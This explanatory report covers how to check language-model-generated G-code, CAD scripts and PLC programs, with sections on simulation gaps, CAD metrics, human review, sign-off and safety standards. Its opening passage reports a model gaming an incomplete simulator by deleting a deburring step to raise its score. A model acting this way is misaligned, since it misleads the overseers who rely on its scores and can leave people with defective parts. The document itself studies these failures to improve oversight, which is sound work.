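The simulation mostly checks shape. It leaves out clamps, threads, bending, vibration and wear, and does not fully check the tool holder. It also does not check whether the part fits the machine, and six of the 100 parts were longer than the travel of a typical machine. The software uses a power calculation when it makes the standard plan, but when the language model changes the depth or feed, the software as described only keeps speed and feed within the machine's maximums, so a deep cut at the highest permitted feed could get through.

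A model that gets feedback from an incomplete simulation may also improve the score while making the part worse. In one example, the first version gouged 7.5 percent of the surface. The model deleted the deburring operation, which removes sharp edges, and the next version had no gouges and 99.9 percent of the surface within tolerance. The simulator does not model burrs, so the deletion did not lower the score. The software had also skipped a planned operation to round some inside corners because it had no toolpath for it. The part scored almost perfectly even though the machine would not have carried out the original plan.

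### Checking the plan or the G-code

A machining plan is much easier to check than G-code because it might have ten operations, while the G-code has thousands of moves. A checker can quickly confirm that each tool exists, fits the slot it will cut and reaches the bottom, and that roughing comes before finishing. A machinist can also read the plan and notice if deburring is missing. If the model writes only the plan, it cannot get a coordinate wrong.

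But a plan does not fully determine how the machine moves, so a check of the plan would miss faults that arise later. CNCGEN's operation lists were almost equally accurate with and without stock information, but the cuts were very different. MillBill's software skipped an operation that was in the plan. Its developers also had to rewrite some drilling and tapping cycles because the versions from FreeCAD, the open-source program that writes their G-code, were unsafe.

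It is better to let the language model write the plan and then check the G-code. MillBill does roughly this, since it simulates the G-code rather than the intended path. A designer supplies the part model, so the standard for judging the G-code does not depend on the language model. A quick check of the plan is still useful because it can catch a bad tool choice before a simulation that takes minutes, and it covers steps the simulation leaves out, such as deburring.

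There will probably be less reason to restrict the model to a plan as models improve. GPT-6 Astra already comes close to MillBill without any feedback, and might match it with a simulator in the loop. The reasons for checking G-code apply whoever wrote it. A shop that lets a model write G-code directly can run the same simulation, provided it adds the clamps and tool holder, limits the worst gouge as well as the average, and measures the tool in the spindle.

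## Checking a part through its CAD script

The machining checks in the previous section compare the cut part with a CAD model, so they can't catch errors in the CAD model itself. If a language model leaves a hole out of the CAD script, G-code that never drills the hole will pass these checks, so the script needs its own check.

Take a plate measuring 100 by 60 by 10 mm, with a 6 mm bolt hole near each corner. In CadQuery, a Python library for CAD, the script might look like this:

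```
length, width, thickness = 100, 60, 10
margin, diameter = 10, 6

plate = (cq.Workplane("XY")
    .box(length, width, thickness)
    .faces(">Z").workplane()
    .rect(length - 2*margin, width - 2*margin, forConstruction=True)
    .vertices().hole(diameter))
```

The `rect` line draws a helper rectangle 10 mm inside the edges, and the last line puts a hole at each of its corners.

This script specifies the shape and nominal dimensions, but not the material, how far the holes may deviate from 6 mm, whether to mill or print the plate, or the machine's movements. It does record some design intent. The hole positions depend on `length`, so if someone lengthens the plate to 120 mm, the holes stay 10 mm from the ends. If the script used the number 80 instead of `length - 2*margin`, it would build the same plate now, but the holes in the 120 mm plate would be 20 mm from the ends.

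A script can pass one kind of check and fail the next:

| What the check shows | A result that passes but is still wrong |
|---|---|
| The script runs | A flat rectangle with no thickness |
| It builds a valid solid, with a closed surface that does not cross itself | A plain cube |
| The shape is close to a reference model | A plate with three holes |
| The part meets the written request | Four 6 mm holes for M6 bolts, which normally need 6.6 mm |

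Only someone who knows what the plate is for can catch the last mistake, but many generated scripts fail much earlier. In *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026), eight models each wrote one CadQuery program for each of 300 parts. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 built a valid solid, and 432 of those also met the requirements on dimensions, features and manufacturability.

### Overlap and distance

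Most studies score a generated shape by comparing it with a reference model. One common measure is intersection over union (IoU):

```
IoU = volume inside both models / volume inside at least one
```

Another measure is the Chamfer distance. Software picks thousands of points on each surface, measures how far each one is from the other surface, and adds the average distances in the two directions. Some studies square the distances or rescale the models first, so published scores are not comparable between papers, as *CAD-WAM* (2026) warns. Rescaling every model to the same size also hides scale errors, because a 10 mm cube and a 100 mm cube then get the same score.

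Both measures change very little when a bolt hole is missing. The correct plate has a volume of 58,869 cubic millimetres and the plate with three holes has 59,152, so the IoU is 0.995. A plate with no holes scores 0.981. Drilling one hole in completely the wrong place gives 0.990, a lower score than leaving it out. The Chamfer distance for the missing hole is about 0.03 mm, roughly the same as for a plate that has all its holes but is 0.045 mm too thick.

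Two other measures catch this fault, but each has a weakness. The Hausdorff distance, which *TraceCAD* (2026) uses to expose the worst local error, is the largest deviation rather than the average. It is 5 mm for the missing hole, but also 5 mm if the plate has sharp corners where the reference has corners rounded to a 12 mm radius, a difference that may not matter. The Euler characteristic depends on the number of through holes. It is −6 for the correct plate and −4 for the faulty one, but does not change if a hole has the wrong diameter or position.

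*DrawScore* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why small features count for so little in the IoU. If an error shrinks by half in every direction, its weight falls to an eighth. The paper's score instead compares the lines in three engineering-drawing views, where the weight falls only by half. Of 1,007 models from CAD agents with an IoU of at least 0.95, 190 scored below 0.95 on the drawing lines. But the drawing score is still an average, and the plate with three holes would score about 0.976 and pass a threshold of 0.95.

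A more basic problem for a checkpoint is that a new part has no reference model, since anyone who had a correct one would not need to generate the part. If an engineer has supplied a drawing, DrawScore can compare the generated model with it. Chen, Lu and colleagues tested DrawScore on 20 harder parts, using it to choose among eight candidates for each. The average IoU rose only from 0.524 to 0.534, while always choosing the best candidate would have given 0.719.

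In *Test-Time Scaling for CAD Generation via Verifier-Free Consensus Selection*, Haag, Kaçan and colleagues (2026) pick the candidate that most resembles the others, without using an outside standard. This reduced the Chamfer distance by 1 to 10 percent compared with a random choice. It is an easy way to discard an odd result, but if most candidates lack a required hole, the selected one will too. The method also rescales the candidates before comparing them, so it ignores absolute dimensions even when the request states them.

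### CADSmith

Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani (2026), in *CADSmith*, check each part against the request while generating it. One language-model agent turns the request into a plan with dimensions and hole counts, and another writes the CadQuery script with the library's documentation at hand. Two correction loops follow:

1. The inner loop runs the script. If it fails, an agent reads the error message and repairs the code, up to three times.
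2. The outer loop checks the shape. The CAD software measures its overall dimensions and volume, counts its faces and edges, and rejects any invalid solid. A stronger language model then compares these measurements, the code and three rendered images with the request. If it finds a fault, another agent revises the script, up to five times.

The team wrote 100 requests and a reference script for each by hand.

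| Version | Scripts that ran | Median IoU | Mean Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt by a single model | 95% | 0.81 | 28.37 |
| CADSmith without images | 99% | 0.956 | 18.19 |
| CADSmith | 100% | 0.963 | 0.74 |

The stronger model accepted 88 of the 100 parts on the first attempt, so much of the improvement in IoU probably came from the plan and the documentation rather than the outer loop. The images mainly prevented a few badly wrong shapes, which is why they changed the mean distance much more than the median IoU.

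The scores also depend on how the software computes them. The medium-difficulty parts had a median IoU of only 0.77, although almost all of their surface points were within 1 mm of the reference. The software divided the parts into 1 mm cubes to calculate IoU, which probably distorts thin parts.

One faulty part, a quadcopter frame with small gaps between the arms and the central hub, passed every check. Its IoU was 0.985, its measurements looked right, and the gaps were hard to see in the images. A frame made from that CAD model could come out in pieces.

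### Testing the requirements directly

Mallis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTESTS*, replace similarity with short programs that each test one requirement. For the plate, two of the tests could be:

```
assert plate.solids().size() == 1
assert plate.faces("%CYLINDER").size() == 4
```

The first test requires a single connected solid, and the second requires four cylindrical faces, one for each hole wall. The plate with three holes fails the second test, however small the missing hole is. A failed test also shows what to fix. In one of the team's examples, a disc should have had five cylindrical faces, one for the rim and one for each of its four holes, but the test counted eight. The holes were so close to the edge that they broke through it and cut the rim into four pieces.

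Tests also accept designs that differ from a reference in ways the request allows. If someone asks for a four-legged table without specifying leg thickness, a table with thicker legs than the reference can pass.

A language model wrote the tests from each request without seeing the reference model. The team then ran the tests on the reference and on deliberately faulty versions of it, as in the fault seeding described earlier for PLC properties, and the language model revised the tests for up to four rounds. For detailed requests, the revised tests caught 79 percent of a separate set of faults not used in the revision, up from 64 percent before revision.

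The tests matched expert judgments better than the Chamfer distance did. Five experts judged 125 generated models. Given one model that most of them had accepted and one that most had rejected, the share of requirements passed ranked the pair correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with about 67 percent for the Chamfer distance. The experts agreed only moderately with one another.

The benchmark has 200 parts, with about 15 tests for each request. These are some of the results for the detailed requests, which give exact dimensions:

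| Method | Scripts that ran | Parts that passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| Text2CAD, a model trained specifically for CAD | 99.5% | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with error messages from running the script | 100% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, also writing and running its own tests | 100% | 62.5% |

In one run of the last kind, a test found two separate solids where the request called for one, and the model moved the pieces so that they overlapped. The same one-line test would probably have caught the error in the quadcopter frame. But when a model writes both the script and the tests, both can contain the same misreading, as happened with the gripper program. A person should at least read the list of tests, which is usually easier than judging the shape from a picture.

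Rendered images hardly helped in this study. With GPT-5.2, they raised the share of parts passing every test from 48 to 48.5 percent. This is consistent with CADSmith's results, because an image can reveal a grossly wrong shape but is a poor way to check whether a hole is 6 mm wide.

### More complex parts

*Text2CAD-Bench*, by Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), sorts parts by geometric difficulty. Level 1 has simple shapes, level 2 combines shapes and adds standard features, and level 3 includes freeform surfaces and profiles swept along a curve. The models got up to three retries when a script failed.

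| Model | Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | No valid shape | 11% | 20% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | IoU of valid shapes | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Text2CAD | No valid shape | 11% | 6% | 2% |
| Text2CAD | IoU of valid shapes | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Text2CAD almost always produced a shape on level 3, but the shape was rarely close to the right one. The IoU rows leave out every failed script, which can make a worse method look better. When DeepSeek-V3.2 had to write a simpler command language instead of CadQuery, its failure rate on level 1 rose from 13 to 67 percent, yet its average IoU rose from 0.54 to 0.71 because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the parts that didn't fail were mostly the easier ones.

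Newer models are much stronger. Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, gave GPT-6 Astra 12 text requests based on real engineering practice. All 12 results met every listed requirement, and 11 were valid solids. But some had gaps in structures that should have been continuous, or drive components with nothing holding them in place. The checklist didn't cover continuity or support of this kind, presumably because an engineer would take them for granted. Checking for such unlisted requirements becomes more important as models get better at meeting the listed ones.

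A checklist can easily miss design intent. Zou and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra rebuild 11 existing parts as editable models. Six were valid solids, and only four of these passed all ten dimension changes the team tried. In one model, making a housing deeper added material that closed its holes. Singh and colleagues found a similar fault in a flange, where the generated program tied the circle of bolt holes to the flange's radius. The part behaved correctly at its default size, but at the smallest radius the simulated stress was three times that of the reference. A checker can look for such faults by rebuilding the part with several values of each parameter and running the same tests each time.

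### Asking before drawing

A test based on a request can only check what the request specifies. If someone asks for "four 6 mm holes near the corners", the model has to choose the distance from the edges, and no test based on that request can show that the distance is wrong.

*Clarify Before You Draw* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts a clarifying agent before the one that writes the script. This agent checks the request for missing dimensions and conflicts, such as two different diameters for one hole. If it finds any, it asks all its questions in one message and rewrites the request using the answers. Otherwise it passes the request on unchanged.

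The team tested this on 2,469 requests. Another language model had made about half of them incomplete or contradictory, and it also simulated the user. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing all the scripts, adding the clarifying agent cut the mean Chamfer distance by 89 percent and the share of invalid results from 14.6 to 4 percent.

The agent scored lower with real people than in the simulated test. Annotators rewrote 100 requests to make them ambiguous and then answered the agent's questions. Experts gave the agent 0.79 out of 1 for resolving the ambiguity, compared with 0.93 from an automatic judge in the simulated test. The agent still did better than the three general-purpose models in the comparison.

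Even this second test was easier than real use, because the annotators could see the original dimensions. A real user may not know the bolt spacing and may guess. Nothing prompts the agent to ask about a dimension that is clear but wrong, such as a 6 mm hole for an M6 bolt. Still, the question "How far are the holes from the edges?" prompts the user to measure, which a finished model with an invented distance would not do.

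### Before or after CAM

A wrong diameter takes seconds to correct in the script, but if it is found only after machining, the block of metal and the machine time may be wasted. The script is also much easier to read than G-code. In the script, `hole(diameter)` refers to a value of 6 set a few lines earlier. A milling program with a 4 mm cutter would make the same hole by moving the cutter's centre around a circle with a 1 mm radius, so the reader would have to work out the diameter from the path and the cutter size.

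A correct CAD model can still lead to a bad part. CAM software may choose an unsuitable cutter, the post-processor may mistranslate a move, and the operator may load a tool of the wrong length. In 3D printing, slicers and mesh-repair tools add their own defects, as GlitchFinder showed. Some correct shapes are also impossible to make as drawn. For example, a round cutter cannot mill a pocket with sharp inside corners. Singh and colleagues check for walls thinner than 1 mm and for very narrow or deep holes, but they describe these checks as general screens that do not certify that a workshop can make the part.

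A part therefore needs both checks, and it helps to write some requirements so that they apply at both stages. Counting cylindrical faces works only on the CAD model, but the requirement that a 5.9 mm pin pass through the plate at four given points can also be tested on the simulated stock after the last cut, and then on the real plate with a real pin.

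## Human review and sign-off

Most of the checks described so far end with a person reviewing the result. An engineer decides whether a counterexample could happen on the real conveyor, a machinist looks at a simulated cut, and somebody signs the form that releases the program. Before signing, that person may have read the code, judged evidence about it, or watched the machine run it for the first time. Each of these methods catches faults that the others miss.

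### Reading the code

How much a reader can judge depends on the kind of code.

| Code | What a reader can judge | What a reader easily misses |
|---|---|---|
| One ladder rung | Which conditions switch the output on | The effect of other rungs and their order |
| State machine in Structured Text | Whether each transition matches the description | A transition that nobody wrote |
| CAD script | Dimensions and how they depend on each other | Shapes that meet or overlap in an unexpected way |
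| Thousands of lines of G-code | Units, offsets and the first moves of each tool | One wrong coordinate among the rest |

A plant electrician can follow a ladder rung as easily as a relay circuit, but a rung that is correct by itself can still go wrong in combination with others. In the reversing-motor program from the section on proofs, the forward line was correct, but the line below it was missing a condition. To find the fault, a reader has to remember that the forward line runs before the reverse output changes.

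In a state machine, a reader can compare each transition with the description. Here is the gripper program that never opened, rewritten as a state machine:

```
CASE state OF
  HOLDING:   IF at_receiver THEN state := RELEASING; END_IF;
  RELEASING: open_gripper := X22;
             IF X22 THEN state := DONE; END_IF;
END_CASE;
```

This code is tidy, and it looks right to anyone who doesn't know that `X22` turns on only after the receiver has the workpiece. Missing transitions are even harder to notice. A program with twelve states has 132 possible transitions from one state to another. If it contains 20 of them, the reader has to check those 20 and also consider whether any of the other 112 should exist, such as one from "lifting" to "stopped" when the air pressure fails.

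Nobody can usefully read a long G-code program from beginning to end, because 10,000 lines at five seconds each would take almost 14 hours. A machinist can instead read the lines after each tool change, which set the offsets, spindle speed and first approach, and view the rest as a plotted path.

### Judging evidence about the code

An engineer can judge a counterexample much more quickly than a program. In the motor example, the engineer only has to decide whether an operator could press forward and reverse together. An engineer who decides too quickly might dismiss the counterexample because nobody presses both buttons. But pressing reverse alone while the motor runs forwards leads to the same fault, and the checker printed only the shortest route to the fault. It is safer to add "never both buttons" as an assumption and run the checker again, which would show the second route.

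Reviewing a pass takes more judgement than reviewing a failure, because the reviewer has to ask what the check covered. A report of 20 satisfied properties is of little use if none of them covered the interlock or if the simulation left out the clamps. SemaPLC helps a little by listing the checks that are still unresolved when it runs out of repair attempts. Tu and colleagues intend this list as a guide for the engineer's review.

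Simulations let a reviewer notice problems nobody thought to specify, such as a workpiece with nothing supporting it. But a cutter that clears a clamp by 1 mm looks much like one that touches it, so the reviewer needs the smallest clearance as a number.

For a change to an existing program, the most useful evidence is a comparison with the old version. The comparison works best if the language model changes as little as possible. If it rewrites 400 lines to change one timer, the reviewer has to find that change among all the rearranged code. Siemens says that when engineers upload a revised equipment list to its agent for process plants, the agent proposes changes only where the data differs.

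### Experts who read AutoPLC's programs

Yang and colleagues asked five people to assess programs from AutoPLC, which uses compiler messages to repair its code. Three were engineers with 8, 7 and 2.5 years of PLC experience, and two were doctoral candidates with three years each. They submitted 65 ratings, 41 of them for programs that compiled. These programs averaged 4.18 out of 5 for correctness and 4.53 for safety, and the experts judged only one of the 41 unable to perform its required task.

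In the earlier test runs, however, about half of AutoPLC's compiled programs failed at least one test. The figures are not directly comparable, because the two samples differ and a program rated 4 can still contain a fault. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the readers missed faults that running the programs would have exposed. The expert scores for LLM4PLC have the same weakness.

The experts' comments are more informative than their scores. The engineer with seven years of experience accepted seven of his ten programs. He pointed out that one did not handle a frequency of zero or below, which could cause an error while the machine was running. Another reviewer noticed the interlock that did not account for relay delays. A compiler could not have found either problem, because finding them depends on knowing how equipment behaves.

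The experts also rated 24 programs that had failed to compile, but only for usefulness as a reference. The average ratings for the three sets of tasks ranged from 4.30 to 4.89. One participant wrote that such a program could be "deployed as-is", although no PLC could have run it. The participant may have meant that it needed only a small repair, but the remark shows how convincing a program can look even when it does not compile.

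### What Spec2Control's time saving leaves out

*Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the automation company ABB that generates function block diagrams for process plants such as refineries. Its input is a control narrative, a prose document in which the customer's engineers describe how the plant should behave. For example, the narrative for one reactor allows acid to flow only while the level is between 20 and 90 percent.

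Spec2Control used GPT-5 to generate diagrams for 65 sections from ten narratives. The team compared these with expert-reviewed reference diagrams. Spec2Control found the right control strategy every time, made 98.6 percent of the connections for that strategy correctly and set 168 of 173 alarm parameters correctly. The mistakes included a valve missing from a paper mill's diagram, a wrong connection to a ratio controller, and alarm values that did not appear in the narrative.

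The comparison left out the "glue logic" (the timers, arithmetic and true-or-false expressions that join the main blocks) because there are many valid ways to write it. Koziolek and colleagues say this is also the hardest part for a person to check. Their small block library made some safety features awkward to build, so GPT-5 sometimes improvised logic for them and sometimes omitted them. A missing feature doesn't look like an error on the diagram, so a reviewer finds it only by going through the narrative line by line.

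The headline saving of 94 to 96 percent of human labour also excludes the time for checking that the logic is right. The team estimated this time by assigning minutes to each element, for example one minute per connection. The median estimate was 42.8 minutes per section, with a range from 19.4 to 114.7. They assumed that building a diagram by hand takes two to three times as long as checking it.

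| Minutes per section | By hand | With Spec2Control |
|---|---|---|
| Building the diagram | 86 to 128 | 0 |
| Correcting simple errors | Not counted | 5 |
| Checking that the logic is right | 43 | 43 |
| Total | 128 to 171 | 48 |

With checking included, the saving falls to between 63 and 72 percent, and about nine tenths of the remaining work is review. The table assumes that a generated diagram takes no longer to check than one from a colleague. It may take longer, because a colleague can explain why a connection is there.

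### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly. Controlled studies of people reviewing generated ladder diagrams or G-code are hard to find, if any exist, so the nearest evidence comes from ordinary software.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which expert developers used reviews written by a language model. The reviews drew their attention to other parts of the code. The developers found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The paper also cites a study of 4,335 proposed code changes at a company where developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that others were wrong or irrelevant. Changes also took longer on average to close.

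If PLC engineers react the same way, a generated review full of remarks about variable names could distract them from the interlock. A plant could limit this risk by having engineers check the safety rules before they see any generated comments.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) argues, without an experiment, that people may approve a detailed, authoritative-looking description of a change without verifying it, and that later steps then build on the mistake. In the gripper program, a generated comment such as "`X22`: receiver ready" would have this effect, because it gives a meaning for `X22` that the reviewer needed to check. The reviewer should therefore take signal descriptions from the wiring list. The same paper cites a finding that developers eventually kept only 52 percent of the AI suggestions they received. In ordinary software, a developer can often delete a bad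 suggestion a week later, but a machine may have run it thousands of times by then.

A language model can also review code, but how well it does depends on the type of fault. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of several small Python functions. Claude found all five textbook errors, such as a loop that repeats once too often, in every run. When finding the bug required knowledge of the application and no specification was provided, the detection rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent across functions. A panel of four models from three families showed the same spread. These were small tests, but the pattern probably carries over to PLC code. A model should detect an output that the program never sets, but it cannot determine from the code how long a contactor takes to open.

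### Siemens' Eigen agent and KUKA's deployment

Siemens launched the Eigen Engineering Agent for factory automation in April 2026 and extended it to process plants in November. According to Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work*, the agent writes Structured Text and ladder diagrams, creates test routines, fixes compilation errors and turns a plain-language description of a machine into a complete project within minutes. Engineers are "reviewing output, rather than building from scratch". In the process-plant version, engineers review and approve every result and decide what goes to production.

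Siemens says the agent completes tasks two to five times faster than manual work, with up to 80 percent higher solution quality. For process plants, it initially estimates time savings of 20 to 60 percent on specific tasks. In its announcements, Siemens doesn't say how it measured quality or how often engineers rejected a result. The rejection rate would be particularly useful, because a very low one could mean either that the code is excellent or that engineers aren't reviewing it.

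Review also requires knowledge that engineers have mostly gained by building projects themselves, and an engineer who has only approved projects may not acquire it. Trade advice gives engineers much the same role as Siemens does. Automation World's *Using AI In Large-Scale Control System Migrations* (2026) keeps them responsible for validation, and Brooks-Zak (2026), in *The Control Engineering Skills That Matter More as AI Capabilities Expand*, says their process knowledge becomes more critical. Siemens notes that tracing a single interlock through a poorly documented plant can take hours. Its agent can help by answering questions about which signals connect to what, provided the engineer confirms important answers with the ordinary cross-reference list in the engineering software.

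Tu and colleagues have built SemaPLC into iiQWorks, the engineering software of robot maker KUKA. They run openly available DeepSeek models on company servers to keep project code in-house. Programming and debugging a typical custom project used to take about one person-month. In reports from several internal projects, development time fell by an average of 45 percent, or about nine working days.

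One engineer described an urgent request that arrived the day before a holiday. The team had expected to work overtime but finished the code in a day. When the engineer told the story, nobody had yet tried the program at the customer's site. The project reports also cover development, and Tu and colleagues give no figures for faults found during review or commissioning. The 45 percent figure is therefore evidence of faster programming, but it remains unclear whether some of the time saved is later spent debugging beside the machine.

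### When there is too much to review

A large plant can have thousands of control diagrams. At 43 minutes each, 3,000 diagrams would take one engineer about 2,140 hours to check, which is more than a working year. Spec2Control takes about an hour to process a narrative with six or seven sections. Running day and night, it could produce about 156 diagrams a day. Checking them all would take 18 or 19 engineers, each spending six hours a day on review.

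Plants are unlikely to hire more engineers to review the diagrams, so the same few would probably spend less time on each one. Kersting and Benndorf mention a five-level scale for the user's role, from full control to passive observation. An engineer who approves 80 diagrams a day is close to being an observer, even if their title is approver.

Reviewing a random sample is a poor substitute for reviewing every module. If an agent has generated 500 pump modules and ten are faulty, a reviewer who checks 50 at random has a 35 percent chance of seeing none of the faulty ones. If only one is faulty, the chance of missing it is 90 percent. Sampling gives a fair idea of the general quality of the agent's work, but it cannot show that an interlock in an unreviewed module is correct.

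Review works better when people have fewer different things to check. Siemens' agent builds control modules from templates in the project library, so an engineer can check the pump template thoroughly once. Ordinary software can then confirm that all 500 modules match the template and compare their alarm limits with the equipment list. The engineer can spend the remaining time on the logic that does not come from a template, which Koziolek and colleagues expect to be the hardest to review.

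### Supervising the first run

Someone at the machine can see facts that the code and the simulation do not contain, such as the tool that is actually in the spindle. Machinists therefore run a new G-code program cautiously the first time:

- In a dry run, the machine follows the path without cutting, either with no stock in place or with the whole path raised above it.
- In single-block mode, the controller stops after each line and waits for the operator to press a button.
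- With reduced rapids, the operator turns rapid moves down to a fraction of their normal speed.
- In first-part inspection, someone measures the first finished part before the machine makes another.

Reducing the rapid traverse rate gives the operator time to react. A tool moving at 1,000 inches per minute travels 212 mm in half a second, compared with 11 mm at 5 percent of that speed.

The wrong tool from the section on cutting paths shows how this works. The tool table lists a length of 120 mm, but the tool is 140 mm long, and the program sends the tip to 5 mm above the part. The operator pauses the move on the way down and reads on the screen that 25 mm remain. The operator can see that the tip is only 10 mm above the part, so finishing the move would drive the tool into it.

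Each technique also has limits. Many controllers replace the programmed feed rates during a dry run, so a feed of 180 instead of 18 goes unnoticed. Running 10,000 lines in single-block mode would take more than five hours at two seconds per line, so operators normally use it for each tool's first approach and then let the program run. First-part inspection finds a misplaced hole only after the cut, when the part may already be scrap, and it doesn't reveal near misses, such as the holder passing half a millimetre from a clamp.

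A model that can read images might help the operator compare the program with the state of the machine. In *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining*, Hashem Pour, Mahjourian and Nguyen (2025) gave GPT-4.1 sixteen pairs, each with a short G-code program and a screenshot of a lathe's control screen. Three lights on the screen show whether the collet is clamping the workpiece and whether the X and Z axes have found their reference positions. The model had to read the lights, judge the code, and decide whether the two were compatible. For example, the program must not start the spindle while the collet is open.

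| Correct out of 16, full screenshot | Without examples | With seven examples |
|---|---|---|
| Is the G-code valid? | 14 | 15 |
| Do the code and the screen agree? | 11 | 12 |
| Is the collet clamped? | 11 | 5 |

The model judged the text well but the screen badly. The light was on in nine of the sixteen screenshots, so always answering "clamped" would have scored nine, well above the model's score with examples. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and a current one would probably read three lights much more reliably. Even so, the controller already has the clamp's state as a signal, and a line of PLC code can use it to block the spindle. Image reading is more promising for things that have no sensor, such as a clamp in the wrong place. The test did not measure how well human operators do the same job.

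The first run of a PLC program can reveal some faults within seconds. If an engineer has assumed the wrong wiring for the stop button, for example, the motor won't start when someone first presses start. But a first run tests only one sequence of inputs. The reversing motor's 10-millisecond fault would probably go unnoticed, because it is too brief to see and the mechanical link between the contactors may prevent any damage.

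### What a signature covers

A signature is of little use unless it identifies exactly what the person approved. For a G-code program, the approved items are the file, ideally identified by its hash, and the tools, offsets, fixtures and stock that the checks assumed. For a PLC program, they are the compiled version, the stored settings and the list of properties and tests that passed. Several ordinary changes can later invalidate the approval, including some that leave the file untouched.

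| Change after approval | Does the approved file change? | What may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| An operator edits a feed rate at the machine | Usually, if the edit is saved | Limits on cutting forces |
| A technician edits PLC logic while it runs | No, only the copy in the controller | Any proof or test |
| A technician changes a stored timer setting | No | Proofs that depend on the delay |
| An operator changes a tool length or work offset | No | The collision check |

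Many PLCs allow online edits, which change the program while the machine is running. Technicians value them because stopping a production line is expensive. After such an edit, the signed file on the server no longer matches the program on the controller. A nightly comparison would reveal the edit, but only after the machine had run it. For sign-off to control what the machine runs, the controller must block edits from anyone without permission, for example with a key switch or a password.

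Changing a setting can be just as serious. Suppose the approved motor program waits 100 milliseconds between switching off the forward output and switching on the reverse one, and a technician who wants a faster conveyor reduces this to 20. The contactors from the section on proofs take 15 milliseconds to close and 40 to open, so the reverse contactor can now close 5 milliseconds before the forward one opens. If the delay is stored separately from the code, the program's hash still matches the approved version.

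Offsets are harder to approve because operators have to change them. As a tool wears, an operator may correct its offset by 0.02 mm several times a shift, and nobody would repeat the approval each time, so the approval can cover a range. If the simulation showed 5 mm of clearance between the tool and the nearest clamp, the plant might allow corrections of up to 0.5 mm and require a new check for anything larger. A short program can compare the tool table with these limits before each start. It would catch someone typing 2.0 instead of 0.02, but not a 140 mm tool that the table still lists as 120 mm.

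SemaPLC cancels every verdict after any edit, and rerunning its checks takes only computing time. If people had to repeat a 43-minute review after each edit, they would soon avoid the procedure. A reasonable compromise is to rerun all the automatic checks and have the engineer read the changed lines and every other place in the program that uses the same variables.

### Current guidance, standards and law

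The most direct official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. Agencies from several other countries contributed, and NSA (2025) announced the document's release on 3 December 2025. It is guidance for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, not law.

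CISA and ASD's ACSC state in their guidance that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. A model that writes PLC code offline has arguably made a safety decision if it chooses the condition that stops a press, even though it makes no decisions while the machine runs. An engineer should choose that condition. The agencies also warn that operators who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI missed and may lose the skill to work without AI. They recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including voltage readings and their own senses. According to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, the final section of the guidance emphasises human involvement in decisions, failsafe mechanisms and anomaly detection.

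For safety programs, the international standard IEC 61508-3 sets requirements for the software tools that engineers use. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 sorts offline tools into three classes:

| Class | Effect of a fault in the tool | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Cannot contribute to the running code | A text editor |
| T2 | Can fail to reveal a mistake but cannot introduce one | A model checker or test tool |
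| T3 | Can directly or indirectly introduce a mistake | A compiler |

On a plain reading, a language model that writes a safety program belongs in T3, since its output contributes to the running code. For T3 tools, the standard calls for evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. That evidence is hard to provide for a language model, because it can give different answers to the same request and its supplier may replace it within months. If the evidence is unavailable, the standard requires effective measures to control faults the tool may cause. In practice, engineers would have to verify the generated program as thoroughly as if they had no confidence in the model. These classes concern safety-related software, so they do not cover an ordinary conveyor program. A new edition of the standard has been in preparation, and a plant should confirm which edition its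 assessor applies.

The EU's Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery is due to replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027. As adopted, it requires third-party assessment for certain safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A fixed PLC program doesn't fall into that category just because a language model wrote it, since its behaviour doesn't change after installation.

The regulation's rules on later changes, which cover digital as well as physical modifications, matter more for generated code. Someone who changes a machine in a way its manufacturer did not plan can take on the manufacturer's legal duties for the modified machine if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and so makes new protective measures necessary. A factory could therefore become legally responsible as a manufacturer if a technician accepts an online edit suggested by a language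 model and the edit affects safety to that extent. The regulation also requires machinery to record interventions in safety-critical software and to keep a log of uploaded versions of safety software for five years.

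## Documented failures and the checks they got past

The fullest public account of a language model's program going wrong on a real machine tool comes from a small milling experiment in Romania. The best evidence on accidents that hurt people comes from official investigations of machine-tool and chemical-plant accidents that happened long before language models. The gaps those investigations found would exist whoever wrote the code. The table shows which of the five premises behind a checkpoint failed in each case.

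| Case | Check in place | Premise that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Milling experiment, Romania, 2026 | Researchers read the code | A failure blocks release |
| Lathe, Minnesota, 1997 | Running the program step by step | The code plus the stated setup fixes the motion |
| Machining centre, Michigan, 2004 | Speed shown on the screen | Every motion command passes through the code |
| Sterilisation plant, California, 2004 | Manager's password | The code that runs is the code that was judged |
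| Pesticide plant, West Virginia, 2008 | Temperature interlock | A failure blocks release |

### ChatGPT and the missing pocket

*CNC Milling Optimization via Intelligent Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment at the Technical University of Cluj-Napoca. Two researchers started with a working program that the CAM package SolidCam had generated for a Haas VF-3 SS mill. The program machined a car part from a 20 by 45 by 130 mm aluminium block. In the first clamping, the mill faced the top, cut and finished the outline, milled a pocket, drilled holes and deburred the part. In the second, it only faced and deburred the part.

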